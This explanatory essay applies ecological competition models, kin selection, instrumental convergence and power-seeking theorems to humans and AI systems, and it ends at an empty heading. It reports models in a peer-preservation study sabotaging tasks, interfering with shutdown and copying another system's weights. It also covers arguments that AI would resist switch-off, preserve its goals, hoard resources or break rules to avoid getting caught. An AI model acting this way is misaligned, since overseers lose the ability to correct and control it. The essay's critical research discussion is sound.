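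Competitors in the Lotka–Volterra equations only crowd each other, but some modellers have added fighting. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) lets one population attack the other, though the attacker also suffers losses, and suggests that the populations could represent the capital of two computer companies. Affili (2021), in *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, analyses the same kind of model and finds that only one population survives, and that it isn't always the attacker, even when the attacker chooses its strategy well.

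Individuals can also choose whether to fight over a resource. Biologists study this with the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove shares with another Dove and retreats from a Hawk. The names refer to behaviour, so two members of the same species can play differently.

Suppose that the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10. Two Hawks have an even chance of winning, so each expects half of 4 minus half of 10, which is −3. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left:

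| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If everyone plays Dove, each gets 2, but a single Hawk among them would get 4, so Hawks spread. If everyone plays Hawk, each gets −3, and a Dove does better by walking away with 0. The mix stops changing when 40% play Hawk, which is the prize divided by the cost of injury. Both strategies then earn the same:

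Hawk: 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2

Dove: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Everyone would be better off if they all shared, getting 2 each. They average 0.8 less than that because two Hawks meet in 16% of encounters, and one of them loses 10 to injury in each such fight. No player can recover the 0.8 by giving up fighting alone, because they would still meet Hawks.

A simple convention can prevent the fights. Suppose everyone plays Hawk when they already hold the prize and Dove when someone else does. If each player is the holder half the time, they get 4 as the holder and 0 as the challenger, an average of 2. Someone who always fights would still get 4 as the holder but −3 as the challenger, an average of 0.5. Someone who never fights would average 1. Once the convention is established, everyone does best by following it.

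The convention works even if the holder is no stronger and has no better claim. It requires both sides to agree on who the holder is, and it doesn't help those who hold nothing. Since people and their organisations own today's land and power stations, it would favour them over AI systems that arrived later.

But the convention also depends on each side losing more from an injury than it would gain from the prize. Suppose a robot loses only 2 if damaged, because its owner or another machine can repair it and restore its software from a backup. Its expected payoff from fighting a person who fights back is half of 4 minus half of 2, or 1, so it does better to fight than to retreat. The person's expected payoff from a fight is still −3, so the person does better to give way. The robot then takes the whole prize without a fight, whoever held it first. To restore the convention, something else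 would have to deter the machine from taking the prize, such as a court that can fine its owner or an operator who can switch it off.

Some contests are decided by who waits longer rather than by who gets injured. In the war of attrition, two rivals wait, both lose more the longer they wait, and the one who gives up first gets nothing. No fixed waiting time is safe, because a rival could wait slightly longer and win, so the stable strategy is to quit at an unpredictable moment.

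If the prize is worth 4 units and each rival loses 1 unit for every minute it waits, each is prepared to wait 4 minutes on average. The contest lasts 2 minutes on average, since it ends when the less patient rival leaves. Each therefore loses an average of 2 units waiting for an even chance of winning 4, so its expected gain is zero. Together, they lose as much on average as the prize is worth. Unequal rivals may lose much less, because a side that knows waiting harms it far more than it harms the other may give up at once. In a long dispute over a site or a permit, that could favour whoever has more cash, whether or not AI is involved.

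### Where the models fit machines badly

The number of machines depends on investment rather than breeding. Investors build data centres when they expect to make money, so the number can jump within a few years, or stop growing while there is plenty of electricity left. Its growth rate can also change when interest rates do. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) adapt the idea of reproduction to this kind of growth. They measure an AI population in compute and count the further systems that an AI system's earnings can pay for as its offspring. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

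Lo and Zhao include markets, energy, hardware, law and people in an AI system's environment. A pond's carrying capacity may stay roughly constant for decades, but a new chip can double the carrying capacity of an AI system's environment and a new law can halve it. Extinction is also different, because a company that stops running a model can keep the files and start it again years later.

People also fit the equations poorly. Human populations don't simply grow until food runs out, and in many rich countries birth rates have fallen while food is plentiful. If machines took half of the resources people now use, the population might stay the same size but become poorer, rather than shrink by half. The equations track only population size, so they would not show this loss.

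They also assume that each side can only slow the other's growth. But people design, build and repair machines, and machines do useful work for people, so some of the coefficients would be negative. Hernández-García and colleagues treat negative coefficients as a different kind of relationship, such as mutualism or predation, and leave them out of their analysis.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that people, unlike *Paramecium*, can change the conditions they compete under. A government can limit how much land or power data centres use, as Ireland did when it restricted new grid connections. In the worked example, holding the second population's capacity at 150 saves the first from extinction but leaves it half as large as when that capacity was 100. So people wouldn't necessarily be happy with a limit that keeps them alive. The limit also has to last, and the owners of machines would have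 good reason to oppose it.

### What researchers have measured

Most applications of these models to people and AI use words rather than equations. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) predicts that AI agents that serve their users will compete when their users do, for instance over jobs or event tickets. It describes humans and AI agents driven by their own survival as two species in a contest ruled by the survival of the fittest. However, species that compete for a resource can often coexist, as Gause's second pair did, so describing humans and AI as competing species isn't enough to predict who would survive. Bardi goes further and reasons from competitive exclusion, but he asserts that AI is the more efficient competitor without measuring how much the resources used by the two sides overlap.

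Researchers have also built mathematical models, mainly of whether humans and AI might help each other. Lo and Zhao study when AI systems that benefit people would spread, and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, simulates a partnership under different degrees of regulation. Such models can show what follows from their assumptions, but those assumptions include the size of the effects. Lo and Zhao, for example, assume that self-directed AI activity harms human population growth, and illustrate their results with a 2% chance of a shared failure in each cycle.

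Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, applied the Hawk–Dove game and the war of attrition to people and AI systems, and built a simulation in which people working in health policy deal with chatbots. The results suggest that dealings with Claude tend towards cooperation. But they scored each human trait by counting how many of eight earlier papers mentioned it. Rationality scores 0.88 because seven papers mention it, and compassion scores 0.25 because two do. These scores measure what researchers write about, which may have little to do with how people behave in a contest. Some of the AI traits, including autonomy, are assumptions based on what developers say they are trying to build. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether people and AI would fight over anything.

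Nobody appears to have measured a competition coefficient between people and AI. Gause estimated coefficients for two kinds of yeast by growing them separately and then together. No comparable experiment exists with people, although past changes in land use or electricity supply might offer a substitute.

A one-kilowatt chip needs about 0.01 hectares of solar panels in a sunny region, while there are about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person. One chip therefore uses about a sixtieth as much land as one person, which gives a rough coefficient for land of 0.017 if the panels stand on farmland.

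If today's 8 billion people were the human carrying capacity, machines could eliminate them only once the machines' carrying capacity reached 60 times that number, or 480 billion chips. Those chips would use 480 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much power as data centres use now, and the solar panels needed to supply them would cover all the world's farmland. The equations can be used to calculate this threshold from a chip's land footprint, but not to predict whether anyone would build that many machines or whether people would allow it.

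## Does shared ancestry or a shared upbringing reduce competition?

Relatives have a reason to help each other, but they also tend to need the same things. The competition equations leave out kinship, so in them two animals that eat the same food compete equally whether or not they are related. In practice, many animals hold back from harming their relatives, and some die defending them. AI systems share no genes with people, but biology only partly supports the idea that they must therefore compete with people without such restraint.

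### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection ought to eliminate any animal that gives up offspring of its own to help another. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, showed how helping can spread anyway. A gene that makes its bearer help others becomes more common if the others are likely enough to carry the same gene. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier than chance two individuals are to share a given gene. If b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, natural selection favours helping when:

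r × b > c

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the recipient's gain must be more than twice the helper's loss. Suppose an animal with a rare helping gene gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more. Each offspring has an even chance of inheriting the gene, so the helper loses half a copy. The sister has an even chance of carrying the gene, and if she does, each of her three extra offspring has an even chance of inheriting it. That adds an average of 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 copies, a net gain of 0.25. With two extra offspring, the gene would only break even. Hamilton notes that for half-brothers the gain must be more than four times the loss.

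Relatedness counts only the sharing that goes beyond the population average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each animal has one copy of each gene, taken at random from either parent, and 10% of the population carries the helping gene. Help for a random member of the species goes to a carrier 10% of the time. This does nothing to raise the gene's share above 10%, and the helper still pays the cost. A full sibling carries the gene 55% of the time, because it has an even chance of getting it from the same parent and otherwise carries it as often as anyone else:

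r = (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5

The same calculation gives zero for an unrelated member of the species. Any two people have nearly identical DNA, but under Hamilton's rule that gives them no reason to help each other. Hamilton also doubted that animals evolve to act for the good of their group, since helpers lose ground to non-helpers within every group. He expected animals to help their neighbours indiscriminately, for instance with warning cries, only if the risk was very small and the average neighbour was not too distantly related.

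An AI system shares no genes with people, so it is therefore roughly in the position of a stranger. Laws, reputations, trade and habits of sympathy lead people to cooperate with strangers all the time, but it is an open question which of these would work with AI systems.

### When relatives compete for the same places

The simple form of Hamilton's rule leaves out what happens to the extra offspring. If they stay near home and places to live are limited, they push out others, who may also be relatives.

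Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how much this matters. In his model, each patch of habitat has room for N breeding females. A female who helps loses c offspring and adds b offspring, spread evenly over all the females on her patch, including herself. Some of the young move to distant patches, the rest stay, and then everyone on a patch competes for its N places.

Suppose that N is 4, that 90% of the young stay, and that offspring are genetic copies of their mothers. Two young from the same patch have the same mother a quarter of the time. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers grew up there, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If R is the average relatedness on a patch:

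R = ¼ + ¾ × 0.81 × R, so R ≈ 0.64

If a female gives up one offspring to add four, the total rises by three. Of these three, 2.7 stay and displace 2.7 other animals, of which 2.43 (90%) are from the same patch.

| Effect | Offspring | Relatedness | Value to the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own loss | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Gain on her patch | +4 | 0.64 | +2.55 |
| Displaced neighbours | −2.43 | 0.64 | −1.55 |
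| Total | | | 0 |

If the extra offspring displaced no neighbours, selection would favour helping once b was more than about 1.6 times c. Because they do displace neighbours, b must be more than four times c, so that the helper's own quarter of the benefit exceeds c. The threshold would be the same if her neighbours were unrelated to her. When more of the young stay at home, neighbours are more closely related, but so are the individuals that the extra offspring displace. Taylor proved that these two effects cancel exactly in this model, whatever the patch size and however many of the young leave.

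*Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* (West, Pen and Griffin, 2002) describes an extreme case in fig wasps. In many species, the wingless males can mate only with females from the fig they grew up in, and some have jaws that can sever a rival's head. If a male spares his brother, the brother's extra matings come at the expense of other males in the fig, who are on average just as closely related. Relatedness among males varies widely between species because the number of mothers laying eggs in each fig varies, but it had no significant relationship with how badly the males injured each other.

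The lack of a relationship could have other explanations, so the ratio of sons to daughters is better evidence. Where brothers compete only with each other for mates, extra sons give their mother few extra grandchildren, so she does better to produce daughters. If N mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on a patch, the theory predicts that (N − 1)/2N of the offspring will be sons, which is 25% with two mothers and 45% with ten. West and colleagues report that a wide range of insects, mites, spiders and other organisms have the predicted excess of daughters, and that many mothers adjust it to the number of others laying eggs nearby.

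Local competition does not always cancel the benefit of helping relatives. Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, studied bacteria that cooperate to gather iron. As Taylor predicted, keeping relatives close together did not favour cooperation. Moving them in groups did, because they then had relatives to help and strangers to compete with. Whitlock (2011) argues that exact cancellation requires restrictive conditions, although local competition still matters without them. Queller (1994), in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*, offers a simpler approach, which is to measure relatedness against the local competitors instead of the whole population. Hamilton's rule then still gives the right answer. Under this measure, someone who is no more closely related to you than your other competitors are counts as a stranger, even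 if you are all cousins.

### Do close relatives compete harder?

Charles Darwin expected the struggle for existence to be fiercest between closely related species. They have inherited similar bodies and habits, so they are likely to need the same food and shelter. In the competition equations, their niche overlap should be large.

Violle, Nemergut and colleagues (2011), in *Phylogenetic limiting similarity and competitive exclusion*, tested this with ten species of single-celled animals much like the ones Gause used. They put each of the 45 possible pairs in three bottles, with three kinds of bacteria as food. Every species survived the whole experiment when it was alone. In 72 of the 135 shared bottles, one species eliminated the other within about ten weeks.

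Closely related species eliminated each other more often and more quickly than distantly related ones. Evolutionary distance accounted for 46% of the variation in how often one species eliminated the other, and the difference in mouth size, which affects what a species can eat, accounted for 28%. Even when both species survived, the weaker one's population shrank more if its competitor was a close relative. Violle and colleagues warn that conditions in the bottles were uniform and that nothing could enter or leave, whereas natural populations can recover when new members arrive.

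Narwani, Alexandrou and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence that evolutionary relatedness does not affect the ecological mechanisms*, got a different result with eight species of green algae. They let each species fill its container, added a small number of cells of another species, and measured how well the newcomers grew over six days. They tested all 28 pairs in both directions, using 168 containers.

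The measure they used, sensitivity, is the fraction of a species' normal growth that it loses when it arrives among competitors. A newcomer with a sensitivity of 0.5 grows half as fast as it would alone, and one with a sensitivity above 1 shrinks. Two species can coexist if both sensitivities, S₁ and S₂, are below 1. Narwani and colleagues combine them into two numbers, with S₁ the larger:

niche difference = 1 − √(S₁ × S₂)

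difference in competitive ability = √(S₁ ÷ S₂)

The species coexist only if the ability ratio is less than 1 ÷ (1 − niche difference), so a niche difference of 0.5 can offset up to a twofold gap in ability, and one of 0.9 up to a tenfold gap. If both sensitivities are 0.5, the niche difference is 0.5 and the ability ratio is 1, so the species coexist. If the sensitivities are 2.3 and 0.4, the niche difference is 0.04 and the ability ratio is 2.4, so the more sensitive species dies out.

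Among the algae, niche differences explained coexistence better than differences in competitive ability did, but evolutionary distance predicted neither kind of difference. Narwani and colleagues also checked 325 pairs of algae in more than 1,100 North American lakes, and evolutionary distance did not predict which ones lived together.

Distant relatives may need different things, which helps them coexist, but one may also be a much better competitor, which makes coexistence harder. Mayfield and Levine (2010), in *Opposing effects of competitive exclusion on the phylogenetic structure of communities*, argue that competition can therefore sometimes eliminate the less related species. Godoy et al. (2014) describe the results of studies on relatedness and competition as "decidedly mixed". Darwin's expectation that close relatives compete most is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar pair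 of species, but it is too unreliable to predict how AI systems would behave.

### What ancestry implies for people and AI

Ecologists use ancestry as a stand-in for needs that are hard to measure. This is unnecessary for machines, because engineers know what a data centre consumes. AI systems don't eat, don't need clean air and can run in a desert, so they differ from people in food and habitat more than any animal does. They still overlap with people in their need for energy and, to a lesser extent, land.

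A large difference between what AI systems and humans need might not offset an even larger difference in their ability to acquire what they both need. For example, a solar developer can often outbid a farmer for land. The difference in needs would be reassuring if ability mattered as little as it did among the algae.

The lack of a common ancestor removes one reason for people and machines to help each other, but it may also remove much of the competition between them. Females in Taylor's model displaced their own relatives by having more young. Where people and machines need different things, machines can gain without displacing people.

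### Is training an upbringing?

AI systems inherit something from people. Developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then usually train it further by rewarding answers that people approve of. One might hope this training works like a human upbringing and gives the system some loyalty to the people it learned from.

A shared home does not guarantee shared interests. A cuckoo chick pushes a reed warbler's eggs out of the nest, then grows up on food that the warblers bring. Warblers feed whatever is in their nest because it is usually their own young, and the chick benefits without giving anything back. Being raised by warblers does little to change how the chick treats them.

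Training is more like breeding dogs than like the warblers' care, because developers can change the system's behaviour directly. People got friendly dogs mainly by choosing which animals to breed, and a hand-raised wolf is still harder to live with than a dog. Developers can likewise reward a model for considerate behaviour and keep the version that behaves best. But they can only reward what they observe, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

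The human writing that AI models learn from describes generosity and fair dealing, but also fraud, conquest and ways to win lawsuits. Training on it can teach a model how people think without making their welfare one of its goals, just as a con artist can understand a victim without caring about them.

Training on human writing may even increase competition. Because a language model has learned from human writing, it can draft contracts and write advertising copy, and its owner can earn money that would otherwise have gone to people who do this work for a living. Darwin expected more competition between species that inherit similar bodies, and the same reasoning applies here to similar skills.

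### Machines as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec took the family comparison further in *Mind Children* (1988), describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, inheriting its culture instead of its genes. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that people should see AI systems as their descendants. He points out that biological descendants would also change over many generations and might come to hold values we would dislike, so fear of strange successors isn't a reason to object to machines in particular.

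The argument from shared ancestry or upbringing is mostly about what people should value. A farmer who leaves his land to his daughter doesn't see it as the kind of loss it would be if a stranger took it. People who felt the same way about machines might mind less if machines controlled most of the energy and land. But people would still have less of both, and many don't feel this way about machines.

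Taken literally, the family comparison predicts that people would make sacrifices for machines, but it gives little reason to expect the reverse. Natural selection strongly favours parents who feed their young, because the young can have offspring of their own. Selection for feeding parents who are too old to breed is much weaker, although relatedness is one half in both directions.

### Making AI systems predictable

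AI systems that don't care about people might still cooperate with them if each side could predict the other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* therefore proposes designing AI systems to be more like people. The proposal is meant to work whatever goals the systems have, so it could be useful even if alignment fails.

Two sides are more likely to fight if each thinks it would win. People and AI systems may reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they analyse it differently, so Goldstein suggests building systems that analyse information as people do.

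The rest of Goldstein's argument concerns focal points, options that stand out to both sides, so that each expects the other to choose them. Two armies can stop at a river without discussing it because both see it as the obvious place to stop. Human armies can also agree to spare cities, civilians and prisoners because both sides have them. An AI system may have none of these, and therefore nothing equivalent to offer in return. Goldstein suggests making AI systems and humans more similar, perhaps by giving AI systems territory of their own.

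Similarity might help to prevent fights that neither side wants, but it doesn't remove the reasons for wanting to fight. Neighbouring countries with similar languages and institutions have fought many wars. Greater similarity could also harm people, since a system that predicts them well can bluff them more easily. Giving AI systems territory would harm people more directly by leaving them less land. The proposal would therefore make the two sides need more of the same things in order to make agreement easier. That could be worthwhile if the land were desert and the agreement lasted.

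### Copies of the same model

Copies of the same model are the closest thing AI systems have to kin. They have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. If weights were genes, relatedness between copies would be 1, and under Hamilton's rule a copy should help another whenever the help would benefit the recipient more than it harmed the helper.

Animals help their relatives because genes for helping them left more copies over many generations. By contrast, developers mostly reward an AI model for doing its own task well, and decide how many copies to run according to what customers will pay for. A model could come to favour its copies by accident, or because developers rewarded teamwork, but identical weights don't produce that tendency by themselves.

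A model's interests also depend on its instructions. Suppose one copy negotiates rent for a landlord and another negotiates for the tenant. Both follow the same rule of getting the best rent for their client, so one tries to raise the rent and the other tries to lower it. Each dollar one client gains comes from the other. Identical twins can compete in the same way when both want the last slice of cake.

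Copies have a common interest when their goal doesn't depend on whom they serve. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem in September 2026. If all of them aim to get the problem solved, one agent's success is a success for the rest. Lo and Zhao also note that copies can fail together because they have the same weights and often the same infrastructure. Even copies with different users might therefore have a common interest in keeping both working.

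Local competition can weaken any advantage of helping a copy, as it does when animals help their relatives. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips that all run the same model, one copy per chip. A copy that secures a chip for another copy takes it from a third, so there are still 1,000 copies. If rival models run on half the chips, the extra chip comes from a rival about half the time, and helping can increase the number of copies. So copies of a model would gain more by helping each other against other models, or against people, than by helping each other in a data centre they already fill.

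Copies may also cooperate because they reason alike. Suppose two agents can each share or grab. Both get 3 if they share and 1 if they grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against a stranger, an agent earns more by grabbing whatever the stranger does. But an agent that faces an exact copy of itself in the same situation can expect the copy to make the same choice, so the realistic outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. If p is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice:

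expected payoff from sharing = 3 × p

expected payoff from grabbing = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p)

Sharing is better when p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. Many decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. They point out that an agent still gets more by grabbing, whatever the copy does.

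If matching choices give agents any reason to cooperate, that reason is stronger between copies of an AI system than between a machine and a person, whose choices are less likely to match. People would then face opponents that cooperate more easily with each other than with them. For example, copies representing a landlord and a tenant could quickly settle on a rent that neither client would have accepted, although different instructions would make the copies' choices less alike.

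### Do AI models favour AI over people?

Several recent experiments have looked for this kind of favouritism. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films from short descriptions. In each pair, a person had written one description and a language model had written the other. The models tended to choose the option that a language model had described. A small group of human assistants did too, but their preference was weaker overall, so quality alone probably doesn't explain the result.

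Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar bias with CVs. They simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with a language model choosing the shortlist. Applicants who had used the same model to write their CV were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

These experiments show a preference for a style of writing, not loyalty to machines. A model may rate familiar phrasing highly because it is easy for the model to predict. No AI system gained a job or any electricity from these choices. The sellers and applicants who used AI gained at the expense of those who didn't, so this is evidence about people competing with other people. The preference could still matter a great deal to someone who can't afford the model that an employer uses.

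Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, came closer to testing whether models protect each other. They gave models office tasks in which following the instructions would lead to the shutdown of another AI system. Some models helped the other system against the wishes of the people in charge, by introducing errors into their work, interfering with the shutdown or copying the other system's weights to another machine.

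However, the situations were artificial, and the models may have been acting out a familiar story about machines that rescue each other. Protecting another AI system also doesn't show that a model prefers AI systems to people, since it might do as much to save a human colleague's job. To test for that preference, researchers would need to run the same scenario with a human colleague at risk, and another in which saving the AI system deprives a person of something they both need.

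## Would AI systems seek resources for their own ends?

An AI system could compete with people for electricity simply because electricity would serve its goal, even if it didn't dislike people or prefer other machines. Some researchers think resources would serve almost every goal, so almost any system that plans well would try to acquire them. Others expect systems that seek resources to spread through natural selection, because companies copy whichever systems do best against their rivals.

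### Why almost any goal might call for resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable AI system would try to protect itself and acquire resources, even without being given a desire for power, unless its designers prevented this. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would let it search further ahead, so it also has a reason to take over other machines.

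The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a general thesis in 2012, which he called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.
2. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, improves its technology and has more resources.
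3. An intelligent agent will therefore probably pursue these things.
4. People use resources that the agent could use, and they might switch it off, so it has a reason to act against them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gave the argument a mathematical form in 2016. Their model divides the world into regions, and an agent cares about what happens in only some of them. Its actions in any region can use up or yield resources. Suppose an agent cares only about a laboratory next to a forest. Clearing the forest uses 2 units of energy and yields 10, leaving 8 extra units to spend in the laboratory. If those units would improve the results there, then for every plan that spares the forest, there is a better one that clears it.

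This conclusion assumes that the agent is completely indifferent to the forest. The agent would leave the forest alone if it valued it even slightly more than what 8 units would add to the laboratory, or if someone defended the forest well enough that clearing it would take more than 10 units.

### What the best-known theorem proves

Bostrom's thesis is about most possible goals, but there are infinitely many, so it isn't obvious how to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues found a way in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent knows exactly how its world works and always finds the best plan.

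Suppose the agent comes to a fork. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it can choose one of three places and stay there forever. Only its long-run average reward matters, so its goal consists of four numbers, one for being shut down and one for each place.

There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers, such as 1, 5, 8 and 20, to the four outcomes. In six of these, shutdown gets the 20, and the agent does best by turning left. In the other 18, it does best by turning right. The same is true for any four different numbers, so in this sense the agent does best by staying on under three quarters of goals.

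The full theorem compares two separate sets of long-run outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. For every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

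"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average reward an agent could achieve across many possible goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one available outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two outcomes gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

The theorem is about options, and resources are only one way to get them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand when a power-seeking agent would take power from other agents. The fork includes no one else who could bargain with the agent or get in its way.

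Counting all 24 assignments equally also makes sense only if we know nothing about the agent's goal, but developers choose rewards deliberately. If they reward a system for shutting down when asked, it may well end up with one of the six goals that favour shutdown. The theorem suggests that they would have to do this on purpose, because a reward function chosen without thinking about shutdown will usually favour staying on. Real systems also make mistakes, so a system might never notice that more chips would help it.

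### Costs of acquiring resources

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses the example of billionaires to show that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that something is useful from the claim that it is worth pursuing. Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second between the second and third steps of his argument.

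Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds no reason to think it would more likely than not choose to acquire resources. He does find three weaker tendencies. The agent is more likely than chance to choose options that leave less to luck, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later.

The tendency to avoid luck arises because the value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes. Averages are rarely extreme, so the best choice in a long list of options is more likely to be a guaranteed outcome than a gamble. Avoiding luck could lead an agent to seek more resources or fewer, because seizing land by force is a gamble, but so is relying on a supplier who might refuse to sell.

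The tendency to keep choices open fits the example of the fork, but having more choices isn't the same as having more resources. A twenty-year contract to run a power station would give an agent control over a lot of electricity but leave it with fewer choices.

An agent that preserved its goals would be hard to retrain once it had started taking too many resources. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

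Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the downsides for an agent without knowing its desires. But at least one downside applies to nearly every goal, because acquiring resources takes time away from the task itself. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how big the task is.

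Suppose an agent wants to finish a task as soon as possible. At any point it can stop work for ten days to double its resources, which doubles its speed. Doubling isn't worth it for a 12-day task, because it would take ten days and save only six. The table shows the best plan for this task and some larger ones.

| Time needed with starting resources | Best number of doublings | Final resources | Total time |
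|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0 | 1 × | 12 days |
| 30 days | 1 | 2 × | 25 days |
| 1,000 days | 6 | 64 × | 76 days |
| 1,000,000 days | 16 | 65,536 × | 175 days |

The larger tasks probably need more time than this, because doubling would get harder as land and chips ran short and other people resisted. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily change the best plan. An agent that is ten times as fast at both acquiring resources and doing the task should double its resources the same number of times as a slower agent. Intelligence makes acquiring resources more attractive only if it helps with that more than it helps with the task.

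### Goals that an agent can finish

All the tasks in the table are satiable goals, meaning that an agent can fully achieve them with a limited amount of resources. Gallow's example is an agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, since either would delay the milk. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible is an insatiable goal, because there is no last digit and so more resources always help.

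A satiable goal can still lead an agent to acquire a lot of resources if the task is huge and the agent is in a hurry, as in the last row of the table. Once the task is finished, though, the agent has no further use for them. A deadline also limits acquisition, because an agent that must finish by Friday gains nothing from an investment that pays off on Saturday.

Bostrom pointed out that an AI system might never stop pursuing even a satiable goal. A system with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check halves it. The tenth check then lowers it by only about 0.001 percentage points. An agent that cares only about certainty would keep checking, but one that places even a small value on saving resources would soon stop.

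People mostly give AI systems small tasks with a clear end, such as translating a letter or fixing a program. But companies usually want as much profit as possible, and they could give their AI systems this goal, which can never be fully met.

Even an agent that always benefits from more resources might not take everything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say it is still unclear how strong the argument from instrumental convergence is, and they are sympathetic to the idea that the argument may not extend to human extinction. They compare AI systems to countries, which seek power but don't usually try to destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about their rivals' people. Even so, a country can care a little about a rival's people and still take much of their land.

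### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection could lead AI systems to seek resources without reasoning that resources are useful, much as a vine grows towards sunlight. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others.

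Web browsers meet all three conditions. Mosaic and Netscape gave way to later browsers with more features, users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems meet them too, because companies build many different systems, reuse methods and data from older models in newer ones, and drop the systems customers don't want.

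Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have all the same legal options, and occasionally a profitable illegal one as well. The rival grows, and other companies copy its agents. Agents that gain resources and influence also do more for their owners, and those that are hard to switch off last longer.

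Companies and armed forces would also have a reason to supervise their agents less, since waiting for human approval takes time. Hendrycks expects people to start giving agents open-ended instructions, such as to find new ways to make money, without knowing how the agents will carry them out.

A small advantage can be enough for rule-breaking agents to become common. Suppose 10% of an industry's agents break rules when they expect to get away with it, and companies make 20% more copies of each rule-breaker than of each honest agent in every generation because rule-breakers earn more. The ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so after 12 generations about half of all agents are rule-breakers. With a new generation every six months, this would take six years.

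Unselfish behaviour can evolve in several ways, but Hendrycks doubts that these would protect people. In lecture slides on the same argument, he says AI systems have too little in common with people for kin selection to work. He also expects them to gain less from returning human favours as they become more advanced.

He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from Deep Blue, a chess program with rules that people could inspect, to neural networks that even their developers don't fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance. But they could do that without favouring selfish systems, and a program that nobody understands may not seek resources at all.

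Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" very broadly. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in his sense, even if it has no selfish intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts traits as selfish if they expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build smarter systems that are harder to understand. Under this definition, a bookkeeping program that put bookkeepers out of work would be selfish, although it would not seek electricity or land for itself. Markets plausibly favour systems like that, but it is much less certain that they favour systems that seek resources for their own ends.

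### Hinton's competing chatbots

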